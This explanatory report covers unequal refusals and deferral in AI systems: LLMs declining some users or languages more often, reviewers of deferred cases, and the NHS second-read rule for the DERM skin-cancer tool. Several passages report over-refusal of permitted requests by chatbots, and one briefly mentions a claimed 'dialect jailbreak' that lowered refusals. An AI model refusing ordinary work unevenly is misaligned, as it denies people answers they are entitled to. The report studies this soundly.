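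These rates are much higher than in ordinary use because Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some trial users but not all. On requests for censored information, such as how people cheat in tests, it refused women more often than men, and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups. But refusal rates on these requests could also differ significantly between two sets of five biographies for the same ethnic group, so some of the gaps may come from details in the biographies. GPT-3.5 also refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, the team in the paper's title, more often than fans of any other team, and such details could account for some of that gap too.

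### Newer models refuse less, and most gaps have shrunk

Refusals have become much rarer in most newer models, which leaves less room for gaps between users. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models by telling them to play people of different genders, races, religions and disabilities. On a task of rating offensive text, the refusal rate fell from 87% for Llama 2-13B to 0.1% for Llama 3.2-3B. Among Google's Gemma models, it rose from 0.2% for both first-generation models to 13% for one second-generation model.

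Refusals did not depend only on whether the persona belonged to a minority. Averaged over the models, the refusal rate was 14.7% for the persona of a Black person, 12.3% for a white person and 4.2% for an able-bodied person, which suggests that mentioning any race made refusals more likely. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research overestimated the effect of personas, and that the choice of model and task matters more. Telling a model to play a Black person is different from telling it that the user is Black.

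The most recent test, *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), found almost no refusal gap. It tested six models, including Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,307 social media posts about distress, most of which expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, with a sentence such as "I'm Black" or "I'm straight" added at the start. On the posts about suicide and self-harm, refusal rates for marginalized and majority identities differed by at most 2% in all but one comparison, and no model refused marginalized users more. Each model also suggested a crisis line, where the user can talk to a person, about equally often for both groups.

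The content of the models' responses did differ between groups. Gemini-3.8-Flash attributed the user's distress to their identity, without support from the post, in 4.6% of responses to marginalized users in one collection and 8.7% in the other, compared with 0.5% and 0.3% for majority users. Immigrants had the highest rate, up to 34%, but fewer than 3% of responses to them suggested a support service for immigrants. Detailed instructions developed with a clinician nearly eliminated these attributions. Goel and colleagues caution that an unsupported explanation can still be true. But counting refusals would not have revealed this difference. Similarly, *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports no refusals in 450 responses to mental-health questions, but some unsupported assumptions about gay users.

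Gemma-3-12B, a recent Google model, still declined to answer some users more often than others. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to decline when the user said he was a Black man than when he said he was a white man, and 1.8 points less likely when he said he was Singaporean.

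Haq and Saldías attribute the gap to safety filters that react to explicit mentions of race, but their own count makes this doubtful. Of 1,743 responses that failed to complete the sentence, only 38 were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which is an understandable reaction to half a sentence. They reasonably count evasions too, because the user has to try again.

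They also report that writing the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the English of Singapore, brought refusals close to zero, and call this a "dialect jailbreak". But most of the drop seems to come from leaving out the user's biography. When a biography stated the user's identity, Gemma evaded about 29% of prompts from the Black user and an average of 19% from the other two identities. Without a biography, it evaded 4% in standard English, 5% in African American English and under 1% in Singlish. They used only one sentence for each dialect, so the results may also depend on its wording.

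No published study appears to have repeated Poole-Dayan and colleagues' test, with the same biographies, on current versions of ChatGPT or Claude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model never refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the programming interface and refused 0.34% of them on its consumer website. These figures combine seven languages. If each language had the same number of requests and all the refusals were in one language, the rate for that language would be 2.4%.

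### Abstention across languages

The refusal gap between languages has also narrowed. *HealMed* (2026), a set of medical questions that experts checked in nine languages, includes 400 open-ended responses per language from each of several models. GPT-4o refused none of the questions in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused none in these three languages, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none in any language.

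Accuracy has not evened out as much as answer rates have. A Zulu speaker may now get an answer as often as an English speaker, but it is more likely to be wrong. On the benchmark's other tasks, five leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six languages with more training data. The gap was often far larger for open models, reaching 26.8 points for Qwen2.5-72B.

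*FactNet* (2026) shows how little abstention can respond to such errors. It tested GPT-4o on 2,000 facts from three tiers of languages. Out of 100 questions in each tier, the results work out as follows:

| Language tier | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | 76.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| Middle | 62.5 | 34.7 | 2.8 |
| Most errors | 53.9 | 42.6 | 3.5 |

Between the first tier and the last, GPT-4o's wrong answers rose by about 21 per 100 questions, while its non-answers rose by only 1.4. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, GPT-4o was not nearly cautious enough in the weakest languages, though someone who compared only the last column might conclude that it was slightly too cautious.

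The direction of a gap can also depend on the instructions. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek. With an ordinary prompt, two Qwen3 models recognised more of the unsolvable problems in Greek than in English and wrongly gave up on fewer of the solvable ones. When the prompt warned that some problems might be unsolvable, they wrongly gave up more often in French and Greek than in English. With the same warning, a Llama model adapted for Greek abstained most in Greek, on both solvable and unsolvable problems. The adaptation seems to have made the model more likely to abstain in Greek without making it much better at judging when it should.

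### A biography is not a user

Few people introduce themselves with their schooling, hobbies and home village before asking a science question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies may be caricatures and may exaggerate the results. The biographies can also cause refusals directly, as when Claude objected that ovulation had nothing to do with fishing.

According to both 2024 studies, chatbots increasingly store personal details and use them in later conversations, so a model may know a user's background even without an introduction. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested biographies adapted from real PhD students' web pages. Claude 3 Opus answered 91–93% of the science questions correctly for the Iranian students, compared with 95.6% with no biography, but its accuracy didn't drop significantly for the American or Chinese students. The effect therefore didn't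 depend entirely on caricatured biographies, although it was much smaller than for less educated Iranians.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested how fluency affects answers without using biographies. They started from about 174,000 real requests for help with writing and produced 190,911 versions in English of varying fluency. Across 34 open models, the least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent. The answers mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the requests, but not their spelling mistakes. This is good evidence that users can get worse answers without revealing who they are, but it concerns the quality of answers rather than refusals.

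### When a refusal is right

Users who are refused more often aren't always worse off. Li and colleagues point out that too little caution can also harm users by exposing them to distressing or incorrect content. Some differences in refusal rates may also be justified. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked models to answer a survey about abortion stigma as 627 invented people. Llama-3.1-8B refused at least once in three attempts for 8% of the white personas and 75% of those whose race was listed as "Other". Some of its refusals mentioned that the persona was a minor, which, unlike race, could be a reason for caution.

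In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% in standard English, typically because it would not profile or judge individuals, which is a defensible reason to refuse any user. After training meant to make the model treat the dialects alike, the rates fell to 5.5% and 2.9%. The gap in percentage points hardly changed, but the model now refused prompts in African American English almost twice as often as those in standard English.

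This defence doesn't work for the science questions. If a model answers a question correctly for one user, it should rarely need to withhold the answer from another. Its uncertainty about a fact should depend on the question, unless it can't interpret a user's phrasing.

Reducing refusals can also lead to more wrong answers when the model isn't sure of the facts. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, abstained less often on factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same. That change probably helps users who can check the answers but may hurt those who can't.

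## Experiments on what human review does for the people deferred

A chatbot user who gets no answer has to look for help elsewhere. When a clinic's system defers a patient, a doctor takes over, and the usual assumption is that the doctor will decide the uncertain cases better than the machine, and equally well for every group. For each group, the benefit is

correct decisions gained = deferral rate × (reviewers' accuracy − model's accuracy),

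with both accuracies measured on the deferred cases only.

Suppose a system defers 20 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, and the model would have been right in 60% of the deferred cases in each group. If reviewers are right in 75% of these cases, review adds 3 correct decisions in A and 6 in B, so the group that waits more often also gains more. If reviewers are right in only 45%, A loses 3 correct decisions and B loses 6. If they are right in 75% of the cases from A but 55% of those from B, A gains 3 and B loses 2, even though B's members wait twice as often.

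### Doctors diagnosing light and dark skin

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, tested doctors from 39 countries, including 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians, using 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases. For each photograph, a doctor typed up to three possible diagnoses, without knowing which diseases might appear. The main analysis covers the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians who passed a simple attention check and judged at least ten photographs. Dermatologists included the right diagnosis 38% of the time, and primary-care physicians did so 19% of the time.

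Groh and colleagues report that dermatologists and primary-care physicians were both four percentage points less accurate on dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI) than on lighter skin, but the gap varied with how accuracy was measured. For primary-care physicians, it was four points when any of their three diagnoses could count as correct and three points when only the first counted. For dermatologists, it was three points when any of the three could count, which could be due to chance, and five points when only the first counted, which probably isn't.

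The four-point gap between skin tones is about a fifth of the generalists' 19% accuracy and about a tenth of the dermatologists' 38%. But dermatologists and generalists differ by 19 points, so for a patient with dark skin whose case the system defers, it matters much more which kind of doctor reviews it than whether that doctor is equally accurate for all skin tones.

Experience seems to explain part of the gap. Primary-care physicians who said they saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

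The doctors also said whether they would refer the patient, which is a human form of deferral, and their answers differed by skin tone. Primary-care physicians were 4.4 percentage points more likely to want a dermatologist's opinion for a patient with dark skin. Dermatologists ordered more biopsies on dark skin for eczema and pityriasis rosea, two common conditions that aren't life-threatening, but fewer for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer that can be fatal. Patients with dark skin would therefore have more unnecessary biopsies and a higher risk that a cancer goes uninvestigated.

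*Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, a review by Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), found 16 studies that compared doctors' or medical students' accuracy on skin of colour and light skin. Accuracy was lower on skin of colour in 11 studies, higher in three and not significantly different in two. The direction of the gap depends partly on the disease. Some studies found that people recognised tinea versicolor, a fungal infection that changes the skin's pigment, better on darker skin, perhaps because the change is easier to see there.

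Ding and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. Half of the studies tested medical students, who would not normally review deferred cases, and only three measured misdiagnosis in real patients. Two of those three found more misdiagnosis in patients with skin of colour. All 16 studies took place in North America or Europe, so they can't show whether the gap arises because the diseases are harder to see on dark skin or because doctors have seen too few examples. If inexperience is the main cause, doctors in Lagos or Chennai might be equally accurate on dark and light skin, or less accurate on light skin.

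### AI advice helped everyone, but not equally

In Groh and colleagues' experiment, the doctors next saw a suggestion from an AI model and could add it to their list, make it their first diagnosis or ignore it. The model's accuracy was about 47% and very similar across skin types. On the eight main diseases, the suggestions raised the accuracy of the first diagnosis from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care physicians.

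The generalists gained about five points less on dark skin than on light skin, so advice from an evenly accurate model widened the gap in their diagnostic accuracy. The gap did not widen significantly among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that the advice makes doctors consider diseases they hadn't thought of, and that generalists don't know enough about dark skin to tell which of these they can rule out, but they did not test this explanation. Diagnoses for patients with dark skin still improved by nine points on average, so withholding the advice to keep the gap small would hurt these patients.

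The layout of the review screen had an even larger effect than skin tone. Some doctors saw the button for making the suggestion their first diagnosis at the top of the list of options, and others at the bottom. When the button was at the bottom, the first diagnosis was right 12 percentage points less often for dermatologists and 7 points less often for primary-care physicians. An institution that checks its model for fairness but not its review screen could easily miss this effect.

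Asking several doctors also helped. The dermatologists' most common first diagnosis was right 48% of the time, compared with 27% for a single dermatologist. This supports using more than one reader, as the NHS does for some patients, though a second opinion would probably add less than a vote among many doctors. The doctors' confidence would be a poor guide to which cases need another opinion. Most left the confidence slider at its default of 50%, and among the rest, confidence was only weakly related to accuracy.

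### Equal coverage can lead to unequal help

Reviewers can also get a prediction set instead of a single suggestion. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether such lists help people judge every group equally well. They recruited 600 people online, 200 for each of three tasks:

- naming the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, with 20 options;
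- naming a person's occupation from a short biography, with 10 options;
- naming the emotion in a voice recording, with 8 options.

Each participant judged 50 items. A quarter of the participants had no help, and a quarter saw ordinary lists made with one shared cut-off. Another quarter saw lists with equal set coverage, meaning that the lists contained the true answer equally often for every group. The groups were made up of the people in the items, not the participants. The last quarter of participants saw lists built to a chosen average length.

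For each group, Cresswell and colleagues estimated how much the lists raised the odds of a correct answer compared with no help, then divided the largest increase by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means the lists helped with every group equally.

| Task | Groups | Difference in average list length, ordinary → equal coverage | Ratio of benefit, ordinary → equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Four age categories | 0.75 → 3.16 | 1.26 → 1.51 |
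| Biographies | Women and men | 0.03 → 0.43 | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Voices | Women and men | 0.07 → 0.71 | 1.01 → 1.28 |

Equal coverage made the benefit less equal in all three tasks. Suppose that without help, participants would judge 60% of photographs correctly, whether the person shown was younger or older. At the measured odds, ordinary lists would raise this to about 67% for younger people and 62% for older people. Lists with equal coverage would also give 67% for younger people but would lower accuracy for older people to 58%, though this apparent harm was too small to distinguish from chance.

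The proposed explanation is that short lists help people more, especially those with one answer. Equal coverage requires longer lists for a group whose cases are harder for the system, so the group that most needs help gets the least specific advice. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend making the lists equally long across groups, or giving each group a single answer equally often.

One of their results counts against the first recommendation. In the biography task, the lists built to a chosen average length were almost exactly as long for women as for men, differing by 0.01 answers, but their ratio of benefit was 1.34, slightly worse than with equal coverage. Across all the tasks, list length was a better guide to fairness than coverage, but equal length doesn't guarantee equal help. The ratios also somewhat overstate the unfairness. Each is the largest increase divided by the smallest,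 so it is never below 1 and chance differences between groups can only raise it. This matters most for the photographs, which had four groups.

The experiment doesn't quite reproduce deferral either, since participants saw lists for every case. In a system that defers only when the list has more than one answer, reviewers never see the single answers that helped participants most. When there are only two possible answers, such as harmless or malignant, any non-empty list for a deferred case contains both, so it doesn't help the reviewer choose. The findings are therefore most relevant to tasks with many possible answers, such as naming a skin disease.

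### Judges who overrule an algorithm

The people in Cresswell and colleagues' study had only 20 practice items to learn their task, and their decisions had no real consequences. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied professionals whose decisions had serious consequences, using 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large city on the American East Coast between 2016 and 2020. For each case, an algorithm scored the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it, and did so in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

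A strict judge's decisions will lead to less misconduct than a lenient algorithm's because the judge releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. To do this, they had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges practically at random, so they could base the estimate on the outcomes of defendants whose judges released nearly everyone.

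About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The misconduct rate among the people they released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. An estimated 69% of the judges (standard error 14 points) did worse than a random choice would have.

Much of this burden fell on detained defendants. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9% of those released, about 13 people, missed court or were arrested again. If the judges had released all 100, an estimated 14.7%, or about 15 people, would have done so. By that estimate, detaining 17 people prevented misconduct by roughly two of them. The estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that the detained defendants were, on average, no more likely to miss court or be arrested again than those released.

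The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and the more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release. The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, and the worse ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but experience, gender and political party made no significant difference. A court would therefore struggle to pick good reviewers from their CVs and would have to measure their results.

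These findings don't apply directly to deferral. The judges chose which recommendations to overrule, while a system that defers selects the cases itself. Judges might do better on the cases where the algorithm is least certain. They also had little information beyond a written report, and they usually decided before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. A reviewer who can examine a patient or question an applicant has a better chance of improving the decision.

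Results about bail judges may also not apply to loan officers, who have different information and incentives. In an experiment by the EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow an AI that had not been designed to be fair as one that had. If loan officers can't tell biased advice from fair advice, showing them the model's recommendation on a deferred application may bring back the bias that human review was supposed to remove.

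Identical advice can have unequal effects when people follow it selectively. Albright (2023) found that recommendations for lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with the same risk score, because some decision-makers followed the recommendations more than others.

### How a lopsided pile of cases affects the reviewer

The mix of cases that a system defers can also change how well people judge them. Both plain and learned rules tend to defer classes that were rare in training, as the X-ray results above showed. Pesenti and colleagues tested this further by removing training examples. In a collection of tweets, making one category rare in training raised its share of the deferred tweets from about half to about 90% under all three rules they tried.

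They then tested how such a pile affects reviewers by having 226 people each classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. The images came from those that a learned rule had deferred. One group got an even mix, and the other two got piles in which 90% of the galaxies were of one kind. Nobody told the participants about the mix or whether their answers were right.

| Pile | Smooth galaxies judged correctly | Other galaxies judged correctly | All galaxies |
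|---|---|---|---|
| Half smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the others.)

Participants judged the more common kind of image in their pile less accurately and the rarer kind more accurately. The images came from the same two pools in every condition, so harder pictures can't explain the difference. If participants with uneven piles had judged each kind as accurately as those with the even mix, they would have judged about 73% of the mostly smooth pile and 77% of the other pile correctly. The uneven piles therefore lowered overall accuracy by roughly 8 to 11 percentage points.

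Learned deferral can replace a machine's bias with a human one. A model trained on few examples of a class passes those cases to a person. The person sees one such case after another, starts to doubt that so many answers in a row can be the same, and switches to the wrong answer. Pesenti and colleagues found some evidence for this. In the lopsided piles, participants who changed their answer after a long run of identical ones were more likely to be wrong than those who changed after a short run.

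Other research suggests the opposite. People who search luggage scans or mammograms tend to miss targets that rarely appear, so human review would be less accurate for the rare class. Pesenti and colleagues' participants may have differed because they expected an even mix, while an airport screener expects almost every bag to be harmless. A radiologist's expectations are probably closer to the screener's.

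A medical review pile may not look much like the galaxy piles. The X-ray rules deferred 38–48% of the collapsed lungs, but these would make up only 12–16% of the pile if collapsed lungs were as rare as in the training images. With so few collapses in the pile, the danger would be false alarms if radiologists behave like the participants in the galaxy experiment, and missed collapses if they behave like airport screeners. A hospital could find out which error its radiologists are more prone to by adding X-rays with known answers to the pile.

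The classes here are kinds of galaxy, tweet and diagnosis, not groups of people. This effect would harm a demographic group if its members made up much of the class that reviewers misjudge.

### When the machine is the better judge

Deferral makes less sense as AI improves. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

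With gaps this large, a common rule such as "defer when confidence is below 90%" can do a lot of damage. By the break-even rule described earlier, if waiting does no harm, that threshold is right only when reviewers are wrong about 10% of the time. A doctor who is right about 36% of cases should get only those where the AI's chance of being right is below 36%. If the system defers a case to that doctor at a confidence between 36% and 90%, the patient waits longer for a decision that is more likely to be wrong. A group with more cases in that range would face more delays and more wrong decisions.

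That calculation assumes that doctors are as accurate on the deferred cases as on the rest, which may be too pessimistic, since doctors might do well on the cases that are hard for the AI. The test also compared the AI with generalists, while a hospital would normally give cases this hard to specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test was a simulation that didn't establish what happens to patients, and that a hospital study is planned.

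Letting a doctor make the final decision with the AI's answer in hand doesn't guarantee a good result either. Groh and colleagues also tested an artificially improved model that was right 84% of the time. Primary-care physicians who saw its advice ranked the correct diagnosis first only about 31% of the time, because they often ignored the suggestion or placed it lower on their list. They couldn't know at the start how accurate the model was, and an institution that published the model's accuracy might get better results. The model also had an easier task, because it chose from a few categories while the physicians had to name the disease freely.

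### Queues, examinations and responsibility

Nobody in the online experiments had to wait for a decision. The doctors, galaxy classifiers and other participants worked when it suited them, mostly in a single session. A clinician with 200 deferred cases at the end of a shift may be less accurate, and patients may get worse while they wait. Human review that improves accuracy by two points in an experiment could therefore do more harm than good in a service with a three-month queue.

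Tasar simulated a shortage of reviewers but did not measure waiting time. Reviewers saw a random selection of the deferred cases, and the system rejected the rest by default. With review capacity limited to 10%, the accuracy gap between groups was 40% larger than with unlimited review when the groups shared a cut-off, and 37% larger when they had separate cut-offs. Under such a policy, a group with a high deferral rate gets mostly automatic rejections, which are much worse than delays.

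The experiments also leave out most of what a doctor can do with an uncertain case. The doctors in Groh and colleagues' study had only one photograph of each case. In a clinic they could feel the skin, change the light, ask how long the rash had been there, take a biopsy or see the patient again in two weeks. Their 38% accuracy is a fair estimate for review by photograph, which some remote services use, but probably understates how accurate they would be in an appointment. The gap between skin tones could shrink with an examination, or grow if doctors order the right tests less often for patients with dark skin, as the dermatologists did for lymphoma.

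Responsibility is harder to simulate in an experiment. A participant who misjudges a galaxy loses at most a small bonus, while a doctor who misses a melanoma may face a complaint or a lawsuit. That risk could make real reviewers more careful, or lead them to refer nearly everyone, which lengthens the next queue. The bail judges did have real responsibility, and most still did worse than the algorithm. This may be partly because they hear about only one kind of mistake. When someone they released commits a crime, there is a record of the arrest, but a jailed defendant who would have caused no trouble has no way to prove it.

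A hospital could measure the benefit of review directly. It would store the model's provisional answer for every deferred patient, hide it from the doctor until the doctor had decided, and later compare both answers with the confirmed diagnosis, separately for each skin type. It would also record how long each patient waited, to weigh the delay against the benefit.

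## A deployed rule: extra review for black and brown skin in the NHS

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), an AI system made by Skin Analytics, can discharge a patient from urgent cancer care without a clinician looking at the case. National guidance in England calls for a health professional to check the result first if the patient has black or brown skin.

### From a GP's referral to an automatic discharge

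A GP who suspects skin cancer refers the patient to an urgent pathway, where the NHS aims to diagnose cancer or rule it out within 28 days. More than 650,000 people were referred this way in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them waited longer than 28 days, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. Only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer.

At the appointment, a healthcare assistant, nurse or photographer takes pictures of the lesion with a smartphone, usually through a magnifying lens. DERM returns a suspected diagnosis in under 20 seconds. If that diagnosis is cancer or a pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. If DERM classifies the lesion as harmless, the patient can go home with advice to keep an eye on it. In an independent assessment, *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026)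 estimate that DERM might discharge around half of all patients this way and miss a small number of cancers.

DERM has a threshold for each condition, and when a lesion passes more than one, it reports the most serious. Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026) gives the standard targets as catching 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas (the two high-risk cancers) and 90% of basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread. The settings therefore allow DERM to be confidently wrong about one melanoma in 20, though it has done better in practice. DERM uses only the images, so the same thresholds apply to every skin colour.

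The number of patients affected is growing. DERM went live across 18 NHS trusts in South East England in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*). This gives a further nine million people access, according to the company's announcement (*NHS England South East Rolls Out Skin Analytics' AI Skin Cancer Checks*, 2026).

### A rule by skin colour, whatever the model's confidence

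NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the NHS on which technologies to use. It allows services to use DERM for a three-year evidence period, which ends in about May 2028 if counted from publication in May 2025. It tells them to have a professional review patients with black or brown skin, to reduce the risk of missed cancers. NHS England recommends the same "second read" for these patients throughout the three years. For everyone else, it suggests that hospitals consider second reads when they first introduce DERM, then move to automatic discharge once staff are confident in it.

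The rule applies to a group of patients, regardless of DERM's confidence in the particular case. Suppose DERM clears two moles, one on pale skin that scores just below the melanoma threshold and one on dark brown skin that scores close to zero. The patient with pale skin goes home and the other waits for a dermatologist, whereas a confidence threshold would send the first patient to the dermatologist and the second home.

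The rule creates a large gap in deferral rates. At three hospital sites, DERM cleared between 31% and 54% of cases, so without second reads the other 46% to 69% would go to a dermatologist. Under the rule, all cases from patients with black or brown skin do. The rule matters only when DERM finds a lesion harmless, because every suspicious result goes to a dermatologist anyway. A second read can therefore catch a cancer that DERM missed without adding new misses. Its drawbacks are the wait and any unnecessary appointments or biopsies that follow.

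In practice the rule covers Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, but observers often disagree about a patient's type. A brown-skinned patient whom staff record as type IV can get an automatic discharge. Clinical experts told NICE that studies should measure pigment with an instrument instead, but few clinics have one.

### The evidence behind the rule

Hardly anyone with black skin took part in the main studies. NICE reports that they made up 0% of patients in DERM-003 and 1% in DERM-005. DERM-003 had 544 patients and DERM-005 had 617, so the 1% is about six people.

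The main reason is that skin cancer is much rarer in people with dark skin. Less than 0.5% of skin cancers in the UK occur in Black and Asian people, and the high-risk kinds are 20 to 30 times more likely in white people. Among urgent referrals, 6.6% of white patients have skin cancer, compared with 0.4% of Black and Asian patients. Skin Analytics quoted these referral figures from national data in a consultation response that appears in NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*.

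In the same response, the company reported that in everyday use DERM had assessed 1,981 lesions on skin types V and VI and caught all 27 cancers among them. This is encouraging, but a system that missed one cancer in 20 would still have a 25% chance of catching all 27, and one that missed one in ten would have a 6% chance. The result is consistent with a true detection rate between about 87% and 100%. The rate for all skin types together was 97%.

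The 27 also include only the cancers that somebody eventually recognised. If DERM and the doctor both mistake a cancer for a harmless mole, nobody records a miss. Doctors are somewhat less accurate on dark skin.

DERM isn't suitable for lesions on the palms and soles, so they go straight to a dermatologist and aren't part of this record. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely to have them, and NICE says the lesions carry a higher risk of cancer. These lesions would still go straight to a dermatologist if the rule about skin colour ended.

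A missed cancer may also do more harm in this group. According to the company's response, doctors find 79% of melanomas in Black patients and 86% in Asian patients at an early stage, compared with at least 94% in other groups. NICE's *Equality impact assessment* adds that people from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely to die of skin cancer even when doctors diagnose it at the same stage.

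Skin Analytics blames much of the late diagnosis on human triage. It claims that GPs and other clinicians wrongly send one-third of high-risk cancers to non-urgent clinics, where patients may wait up to 12 months. It says this happens more often to Black and Asian patients because clinicians assess their skin less accurately. The company cites national data and a 2015 report in which 51% of Black patients, 39% of Asian patients and 33% of white patients had their skin cancer diagnosed outside the urgent pathway. These figures support the claim of a gap, but not necessarily the company's explanation for it. Some of these patients may have been diagnosed by another route, such as an emergency admission, and some cancers may not have looked suspicious when the GP saw them.

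If the company is right, the worst delays happen before DERM is involved. A second read adds a wait for people already on the urgent pathway and doesn't directly help people whom a GP put on the wrong list.

### What a second read finds

The best estimate of the benefit comes from an evaluation at four NHS sites between February 2022 and April 2023, where dermatologists checked the lesions that DERM had classed as low risk. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)* summarises the results. The second readers overturned 754 proposed discharges (36%), which implies about 2,090 in all. Hospital dermatologists then reviewed those 754 cases and discharged 307 (41%). The second reads led to the discovery of seven cancers, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas.

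The first column of figures below gives these results as rates. The second shows what would happen if cancer were six times rarer and everything else stayed the same.

| Per 1,000 discharges proposed by DERM | In the evaluation | If cancer is six times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned by the second reader | 360 | 360 |
| Overturned, then discharged by the hospital | 147 | 147 |
| Overturned, with further care | 213 | 213 |
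| Cancers found | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Overturned discharges for each cancer found | 108 | about 650 |

The sixfold difference is a rough estimate for skin types V and VI. In the evaluation, 8.2% of the patients GPs referred had skin cancer, while 27 of the 1,981 lesions on dark skin (1.4%) were cancers. If DERM misses the same share of cancers on all skin types, a second reader has fewer missed cancers to find on dark skin.

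Because the yield in the evaluation is based on only seven cancers, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.9 per 1,000. Later data suggest a similar yield. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence* (McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues) reports that 99.5% of the lesions DERM called harmless between December 2023 and November 2025 were free of skin cancer, and 99.9% were free of melanoma. About five in 1,000 were therefore cancers, including about one melanoma.

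Second readers are sometimes more cautious than this. In a study cited by NICE, they overturned 40% to 50% of the proposed discharges at two trusts, one of which also took part in the evaluation. None of these overturn rates is specific to dark skin, where readers with less experience might overturn even more.

One way to judge the extra review is to compare each missed cancer with the delays needed to find it. In the evaluation, there was one cancer for every 300 second reads, and at the lower yield there would be one for every 1,800. If each read delays the answer by a week, the total wait across all patients is about six years for 300 reads and 35 years for 1,800. That would still be worthwhile if it prevented a death from melanoma, but probably not if the cancer was slow-growing and the patient would soon have gone back to a doctor about it.

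On these figures, the NHS is probably giving second reads to the patients in whom each read is least likely to find a cancer. If every eligible urgent patient in England went through DERM, the rule would require about 8,000 second reads a year and find four or five cancers. Giving second reads to all the other patients DERM clears would take about 240,000 reads and find nearly 800. (This assumes the rule covers 3.3% of urgent patients, that three-quarters of all patients are eligible for DERM and that it clears half of those.)

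The rule can still make sense, because the low estimate assumes that DERM misses the same share of cancers on dark skin, and nobody knows whether it does. But for the yield to be equal, DERM would have to miss about 18% of cancers on dark skin instead of 3%, and at that rate its chance of catching all 27 would be only about one in 200. The case for the rule therefore depends more on how serious a missed cancer is, and on the value of learning DERM's real accuracy, than on how many cancers the extra review is likely to find.

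### Protection or burden

Supporters of the rule argue that an unproven machine shouldn't make the final decision about patients whose cancers already tend to be found late. The precaution also costs the NHS little, because only 3% to 4% of urgent patients have skin of types V and VI. Even the company, in its 2026 instructions, advises using DERM "with caution" on these skin types.

Many patients would also see a second read as a benefit. Patients and staff in the evaluation found it reassuring, and Walton and colleagues found substantial resistance to using AI without a dermatologist. On this view, patients with lighter skin are the ones disadvantaged when a hospital stops second reads for them, though they can refuse the automated assessment and wait for a person. The guidance mentions no equivalent option for patients with dark skin who would prefer the quicker answer.

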